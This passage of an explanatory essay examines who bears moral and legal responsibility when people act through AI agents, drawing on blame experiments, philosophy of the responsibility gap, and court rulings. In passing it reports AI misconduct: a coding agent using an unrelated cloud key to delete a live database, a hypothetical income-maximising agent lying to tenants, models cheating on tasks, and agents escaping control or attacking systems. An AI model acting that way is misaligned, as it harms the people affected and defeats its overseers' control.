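| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |

People were punished about a fifth less if they had followed selfish advice, and more if they had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference. The sample was large enough to make this result informative, since the 95% interval for the difference in punishment between selfish AI advice and selfish human advice ran from about a third of a point less to a third of a point more.

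The same evaluators also rated responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the rating was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. Evaluators therefore held people who followed an AI slightly more responsible than people who followed a human, but did not punish them more. Leib and colleagues treat the ratings as exploratory and offer several explanations for the mismatch, including that evaluators may have been unwilling to pay for extra punishment.

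The mismatch may need no explanation. If punishment rose in proportion to the decision-maker's share of responsibility, it would have risen very little.

Decision-maker's share after human advice: 100 − 37.8 = 62.2

Decision-maker's share after AI advice: 100 − 35.7 = 64.3

Expected extra punishment: 4.35 × (64.3 ÷ 62.2 − 1) = about 0.15 points

The experiment could not have detected an effect that small. Its design may also have hidden a larger one, because every evaluator judged both AI and human advice within a few minutes. The leniency that Paharia and colleagues had found mostly disappeared with side-by-side comparison.

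### Whose fault are the biased loans?

Observers may even hold a person more responsible for a mistake when the person works with an AI than when they work with a human colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments in which 1,801 English-speaking online participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and nothing in the stories indicated which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale, either for a team they were observing or for one they imagined belonging to.

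| Mistake and point of view | Human's share with a human colleague | Human's share with an AI | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, own team | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified finances, others' team | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers, others' team | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| Excessive loans, own team | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination, others' team | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
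| Discrimination, own team (repeat) | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The human's share was 7 to 13 points larger with an AI, whether the mistake was serious or only caused overtime. The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy, or how free each member seems to be to act independently. Participants saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the employee as the one who could question or override it. In the second experiment, the AI raised the human's share by 12.2 points, and ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. How much of a mind participants thought the AI had did not account for the effect.

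This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Participants rated autonomy and responsibility on similar scales in the same sitting, so both ratings could reflect a single impression that the human was in charge. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and all the stories came from one bank. If the explanation is right, people should assign more of the responsibility to an agent that is free to choose how to "maximise income" than to a loan-checking system, but the experiments included no such agent.

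The result also conflicts less with Feier and colleagues' finding than it seems to. The scale measured shares of blame, so lowering the AI's share automatically raised the human's. If observers would feel 100 units of anger at two employees who wrongly rejected an applicant, but only 70 if one of the two were an AI, the human could get a larger share of the blame even though there was less of it overall.

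Employee's blame with a colleague: 52% × 100 = 52

Employee's blame with an AI: 65% × 70 = 45.5

The employee's share of the blame has risen, yet the employee faces less anger. Some evidence suggests that the total does shrink. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates by race, age or gender than when a human does. Feier and colleagues also cite work by Daniel Shank and others in which people found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans who worked without one. An experiment that measured blame for each party separately, instead of dividing a fixed total, could show whether the bank employee is better or worse off.

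### My mistake or yours

Studies may disagree partly because they differ in who does the judging. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian reported in 2024 that when people and an AI make a decision together, people assign more responsibility to the AI for their own transgressions than for other people's, and so, in Hüholt and Szech's summary, judge themselves more leniently. A landlord could sincerely believe that the AI agent evicted the family, while the landlord's sister blames the landlord.

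This could explain why principals often report less responsibility when an AI is involved, while observers of a mixed team place more on the human. Principals are judging themselves, and observers are judging someone else. It would also mean that principals who expect others to share their view will be blamed more than they expect. But a principal's decision to act depends on the expectation, so a landlord who wrongly believes that tenants will blame the software has as much reason to use it as one who is right.

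The fourth bank experiment compared both points of view directly. Participants gave the AI 44 points of responsibility when they imagined being its teammate and 36 when the teammate was someone called Jo, which matches Dong and Bocian's finding. But the gap was just as large for a human colleague, who was given 55 points when participants imagined being the teammate and 45 when the teammate was Jo. On this evidence, people excuse themselves by blaming whoever they worked with, and they do so no more with an AI than with a human colleague. People who imagined working with the AI still accepted more responsibility than those who imagined working with a person.

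Self-serving judgement also can't explain the leniency in the puzzle experiment. The people who gave larger bonuses after a machine's mistake were judging somebody else, and they were the ones who had lost money.

### The moral crumple zone

The idea of a person as a "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame in the same way, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

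One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, blamed the operators.

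A presidential commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody had passed on a clear warning. The Pennsylvania operators controlled the pumps but lacked the information to use them well, and other people had decided what the panel would show.

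The bank experiments suggest how such blame could arise in an office, and the researchers warn that staff who work with AI may take the blame for faults in the system. However, the experiments measured reactions to short stories, so they do not show that employers discipline such staff more.

Courts have punished professionals for errors that came from AI. Leib and colleagues describe a lawyer who relied on AI tools and filed documents containing false information in October 2024. A judge recommended a fine of $15,000, and other lawyers have paid between $1,000 and $15,000. These lawyers were the people closest to the error, but they fit Elish's idea of a crumple zone poorly because they chose to use the tool, stood to gain from it and could have checked what it wrote. An employee who must approve an AI's decisions at a rate the employer sets fits the idea much better.

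That employee may also protect the employer from blame, in addition to any protection the AI provides. Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent choose the rents and pays an assistant to click "accept". In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, a person with a real choice drew most of the punishment away from the principal, and the assistant seems to have a real choice. If tenants react in the same way, the landlord has a reason to keep a human in the process even if the assistant never rejects anything. The bank experiments had no owner above the team, so they can't show how much of the blame an owner would receive.

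## Is a person who acts through an AI less responsible in fact?

An assistant who clicks "accept" all day may draw the tenants' anger away from the landlord and make the landlord feel better, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the rents. A surgeon who operates drunk may feel no guilt while a mother feels guilty about her child's leukaemia, but only the surgeon is to blame. Responsibility depends on what people did, what they knew or should have found out, and what they could have prevented. Feelings are evidence of responsibility only so far as they reflect those facts, as they did for the drone overseers whom the AI left with a single option.

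### Does distance change what we owe people?

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that distance makes no difference to whom we should help. His principle was that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. The principle applies at any distance, so Singer concluded that the man has the same duty to a starving child in Bengal if his money would save that child. Singer accepted that people are more likely to help someone nearby, but he saw this as a fact about psychology rather than morality.

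The American philosopher Frances Kamm replied that the pond and the famine differ in too many ways to isolate distance. The man at the pond is the only person who can help, while millions could give to famine relief. She therefore compared two cases that differ only in distance. In both, a traveller abroad is the only person who knows that children are drowning, and can save one by putting $500 into a machine that sets off a rescue device. The pond is beside the traveller in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm thinks the duty is stronger when the pond is near. Her evidence is an intuition that not everyone shares, and Singer would say his argument puts such intuitions in doubt.

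Both philosophers were writing about aid, so even if Kamm is right, it doesn't follow that a landlord has more freedom to deceive a tenant in another city than one downstairs. Someone who kills with a parcel bomb is no less a murderer if the parcel crosses an ocean. So if acting through an AI reduces responsibility, spatial distance is not the reason. Causal and epistemic distance are better candidates, because the AI performs the act and the principal may not know what it will do.

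### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the usual rules for deciding who is responsible fail for learning machines. With an ordinary machine, an operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine is faulty, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Sometimes nobody is. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, society bears the loss and blames no one.

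Matthias then imagines that the vehicle steers itself and has learned from its own journeys which ground is easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the technician can say that she didn't tell it to, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle's mistake came from what it learned on Mars. Matthias also imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child. He adds that machines that learn by trial and error need to make errors to learn, so those errors are not merely defects.

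The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejected all three. He ruled out the machine because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine can't suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

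The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. For some harms that learning machines cause, no person had that control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

Philosophers still take the problem seriously. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents published since 2023. Responsibility was one of the eight main themes they identified, and one paper they quote states that responsibility is easier to determine in fully controllable systems than in unpredictable ones.

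### Control over the machine and control over using it

The first premise is plausible only if "control" means more than controlling each thing the machine does. A man who lets a fierce dog off its lead in a playground can't control what the dog does next, but he is to blame because he could have kept it on the lead. Similarly, a landlord decides whether to use an AI agent, what it may do without approval and whether anyone reads its letters. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without warning of its dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter and suggests that no safer system may have been available. A landlord can nearly always take the safer option of setting the rents personally.

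A person also doesn't have to foresee the details of a harm to be responsible for it. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring, and a lamp fell in and caused an unforeseeable explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1963 that the Post Office was liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children. Similarly, a landlord may foresee that an agent rewarded only for income might deceive somebody, without being able to predict which tenant or with what words.

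Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. If a landlord knows that an agent is unpredictable, the second premise of the gap argument becomes part of the case against the landlord. But a defender of the gap has a good reply. If two landlords each switch on a copy of the same untested agent, and only one copy evicts a family, both landlords took the same risk. If they are to blame only for that risk, they are equally to blame, and nobody bears extra blame for the eviction. To close the gap completely, a critic has to hold that people who take a bad risk are also responsible for the outcome. Most legal systems do, but philosophers disagree about whether luck can make one person more blameworthy than another.

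Responsibility is often hard to assign because too many people had some control. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a problem with its login details. It found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The people who might share responsibility include whoever set the agent to work, whoever left such a powerful key where the agent could read it, and the companies that built the agent and the model behind it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the same spread of responsibility across users, model providers and others when agents break into computer systems.

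Sharing responsibility among several people doesn't always fill the gap. Five people may each make a small, excusable mistake and together cause a disaster for which none of them deserves much blame. But this also happens with bridges and hospitals, and it is no special excuse for someone who knowingly took the largest risk.

Another reply accepts that nobody may be to blame but proposes that somebody should take responsibility anyway. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt no worse than a bystander. The American philosopher Susan Wolf later argued that it is a virtue to be willing to answer for more of what one has caused than one is to blame for. On this view, a landlord whose AI agent harms a tenant should explain what happened, apologise and help to put it right.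 This leaves the tenant better off, but it depends on the landlord's willingness and doesn't show that the landlord did anything wrong.

### A hired man and a program

A human executor's free choice can change what the principal is responsible for. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The dead man had made a free and informed choice, which broke the chain of causation, so in law the supplier had not caused his death.

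The principle protects people who merely supply an opportunity for harm much more than it protects those who order it. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder along with the killer. Blomberg similarly argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for another's free act.

An intermediary who doesn't understand the act doesn't break the chain of causation. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder. Neither the nurse nor the boy had knowingly chosen to kill, so the law treated the killing as the mother's own, even though it happened in a way she hadn't planned.

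If an AI agent is not a moral agent, it resembles the boy more than the hired killer. The main argument that the principal bears more responsibility when the executor is a machine is that there is no second wrongdoer between the order and the harm. Another argument is that using a machine can remove a safeguard. A landlord who gives a harsh order to an employee can expect some resistance, and in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, human executors refused to cheat far more often than language models did. A landlord who gives the same order to an obedient program has removed that check, and so ought to take more care over the order.

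The argument against is that responsibility is not a fixed sum to divide. If a moneylender hires a thug to beat a debtor, both can be fully to blame. If he uses a robot instead, his share of the blame rises from half to all of it, but he has done nothing worse, because he gave the same order with the same intention. An AI may also be less predictable than a long-serving employee, which gives the person using it less control. And the developers who decided what the AI would refuse may have some of the responsibility that the employee would have had, though they knew nothing about this debtor.

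The two arguments apply to different kinds of orders. If the order is exact, a principal who gives it to a machine is about as blameworthy as one who gives it to a person, but loses the excuse that somebody else chose to carry it out. Giving a machine a vague order can make the principal more blameworthy, because a decent employee would have supplied the limits the order left out and a program may not.

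A few philosophers think an AI could be a responsible agent if it could understand moral reasons and act on them. Such an AI might share blame as an employee does. But a landlord who ordered it to do something wrong would be no less responsible, just as a person who hires a killer is no less responsible because the killer is also guilty.

### Three instructions from the same landlord

Suppose first that the landlord tells an AI agent to write to the tenant of flat 4 and falsely say that a court has ordered her to leave. The landlord knows what the act is, who will suffer and that it is wrong. What the agent has learned doesn't matter here, because it did what the landlord wanted. The landlord is as responsible as if they had typed the letter themselves.

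In the second case, the landlord writes only "maximise income", and the agent falsely tells applicants that the damp has been fixed. The landlord didn't order the lie and may not have wanted it. Whether the landlord is to blame depends on how foreseeable the lie was and how easily the landlord could have prevented it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence, under which people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Say the agent sends 200 letters a year, one in a hundred contains a damaging lie, and each lie costs its victim $2,000. The expected harm is $4,000 a year. The landlord could prevent it by forbidding deception and spending ten hours a year checking letters, which at $40 an hour would cost $400, so a landlord who didn't do this would be negligent under Hand's test.

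Expected harm: 200 × 1% × $2,000 = $4,000 a year

Cost of the precaution: 10 × $40 = $400 a year

By this test, the landlord is clearly negligent. The test is lenient, since deceiving a tenant counts as a harm to be weighed against other burdens. If checking the letters took 150 hours, the landlord would not be negligent by this test, but it would be better not to let the agent write to applicants.

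The third case, a harm that nobody could foresee, is surprisingly hard to construct. Suppose the landlord has forbidden the agent to deceive anyone, allowed it only to book repairs, tested it for months and read its records. No such agent has ever been known to forge anything. This one forges a boiler safety certificate, and the boiler poisons a tenant with carbon monoxide. If an employee had done this, the employee would be to blame. Here the tenant seems to have been wronged even though no person did wrong, so this is a responsibility gap if any case is.

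But the gap is narrow. It covers only blame, so the landlord still owes the tenant an explanation and help. It also shrinks as people learn what agents do, because the next landlord to use the same agent will know about the forgery. The example is already somewhat unrealistic in late 2026, since testers have repeatedly caught leading models cheating on tasks without being asked to. New systems may behave in new ways and reopen the gap for a time, but someone who uses a system because it is new can foresee that it may surprise them.

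### Choosing not to know

The landlord who writes "maximise income" may not have thought about lies. Another landlord may suspect that the agent will lie and keep the instruction short for that reason. Philosophers and lawyers call the second case wilful ignorance. In laboratory studies, people cheat more under a neutrally worded goal, which suggests that wilful ignorance could be common.

In 1983 the American philosopher Holly Smith analysed culpable ignorance by separating an act done in ignorance from the earlier failure that caused the ignorance. In her example, a doctor blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know the danger, but he would have if he had read his medical journal. Smith called the failure to read it the "benighting act", because it left him in the dark. If we blame him, it is hard to say whether we blame him for the blindness or only for not reading.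 The landlord's benighting act is giving the vague instruction or turning off the agent's reports.

Under American law, suspecting a fact can be enough to make someone responsible. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents but didn't tell him it was a copy. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the rival's patent. For wilful blindness, the court required that defendants believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The case is close to the landlord's, because the company tried to avoid blame by leaving something out of an instruction.

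By these conditions, the landlord who never considered the matter is at most negligent, and the one who suspected lies and switched off the reports is wilfully blind. A vague instruction isn't enough to show wilful blindness, because managers often have good reasons for telling people they trust to "do what you think best". A useful test is to imagine the agent asking, "May I tell applicants that the damp is fixed?" A landlord who would have answered "of course not" was careless, while one who would have answered "I'd rather you didn't ask me" wanted to benefit from the lie without taking responsibility for it.

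The second landlord may be as bad as one who orders the lie, because the motive is the same and the landlord has gone to extra trouble to avoid blame. But someone who avoids knowing leaves open the possibility that the agent will find an honest way, and might have stopped if confronted with the facts. The philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that wilful ignorance is sometimes as culpable as knowledge, depending on how serious the failure to find out was. That seems right. Failing to ask about a boiler is much more serious than failing to ask about a scratched floor. Either way, people can't reduce their responsibility by arranging not to know, because they made that arrangement knowingly.

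### Delegation and abdication

Mühlhoff's classification of language-model uses helps show when someone has made such an arrangement. It sorts uses by how much judgement the person delegates and how much epistemic control they keep. Mühlhoff treats prompts as "delegation artifacts", records of how the person and the system split the work of thinking and valuing. The prompt "Turn these notes into a letter raising the rent of flat 4 by 150 dollars" delegates only the wording, while "Which tenants should I get rid of?" also delegates the judgement.

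His two case studies are automated grading in schools and the termination of contracts by public officials. In both, he argues, the interface and the institution can hide how much judgement has passed to the model. He thinks people should use language models only as tools. They need to keep control of the knowledge behind the decision, judge for themselves, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation threatens to become "moral abdication".

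Abdication in this sense is a failure of duty, and it does not end the duty. A teacher who lets a model grade essays and never reads them is still the teacher and still owes the pupils a proper reason for their marks. Read strictly, the standard would rule out most AI agents that act alone, including one that sorts a landlord's post. It is more convincing as a rule for decisions that can seriously harm someone, where the affected person has a claim to reasons that a human can defend.

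### The law on acting through an AI

According to an old legal maxim, a person who acts through another acts personally. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This doctrine is hard to apply to software because it requires a wrong by the employee, and a program is not a legal person that can commit one. Courts have mostly avoided the difficulty by treating the program's output as the company's own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

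California has made part of this approach law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban would stop the landlord in the damp case from saying "the agent did it", but the landlord with the forged certificate could still argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

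The clearest recent ruling on a vague instruction is Judge Colleen McMahon's 2026 opinion for the Southern District of New York. It describes how officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, chose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. They gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They didn't tell it to ignore race, sex or religion. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans because the film explored an event that affected Black civil rights. It also flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be "inclusive". The government cancelled 1,057 grants because of the DEI label alone.

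The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had not tainted the final decisions. Ascher (2026) quotes the judge's summary of this defence in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*: "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT". The judge rejected it because the officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She ruled that the classifications were the government's own. The case was easier than many will be, since one official testified that he agreed with the label on the documentary. It also concerned constitutional rights, and a private landlord's liability would depend on other rules.

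McMahon also did not treat the agency's chairman as the one who made the decision, although he had let his name appear on the termination letters and later called himself "the final decider". He couldn't explain why some grants had survived, and the officials had overruled him when he tried to save others. McMahon called his name "a fig leaf". By the same reasoning, the landlord's assistant who must click "accept" does not decide the rents.

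Courts and legislators are now considering the hard case of unforeseeable harm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, partly over a cyberattack that one of its models carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, reports that California's complaint objects to calling an agent "rogue" as a way to disclaim responsibility for preventable harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims, but if the figure is right, it would be difficult to call the next loss of control unforeseeable.

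The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm that may remain despite reasonable care. The main alternative is strict liability, which requires people to pay for harm without proof of fault. The law has long applied it to people who keep tigers. A European directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 extends strict liability for defective products to software, but it binds manufacturers, not the landlord who uses their product. Under strict liability, a person may have to compensate a victim even when nobody deserves blame.
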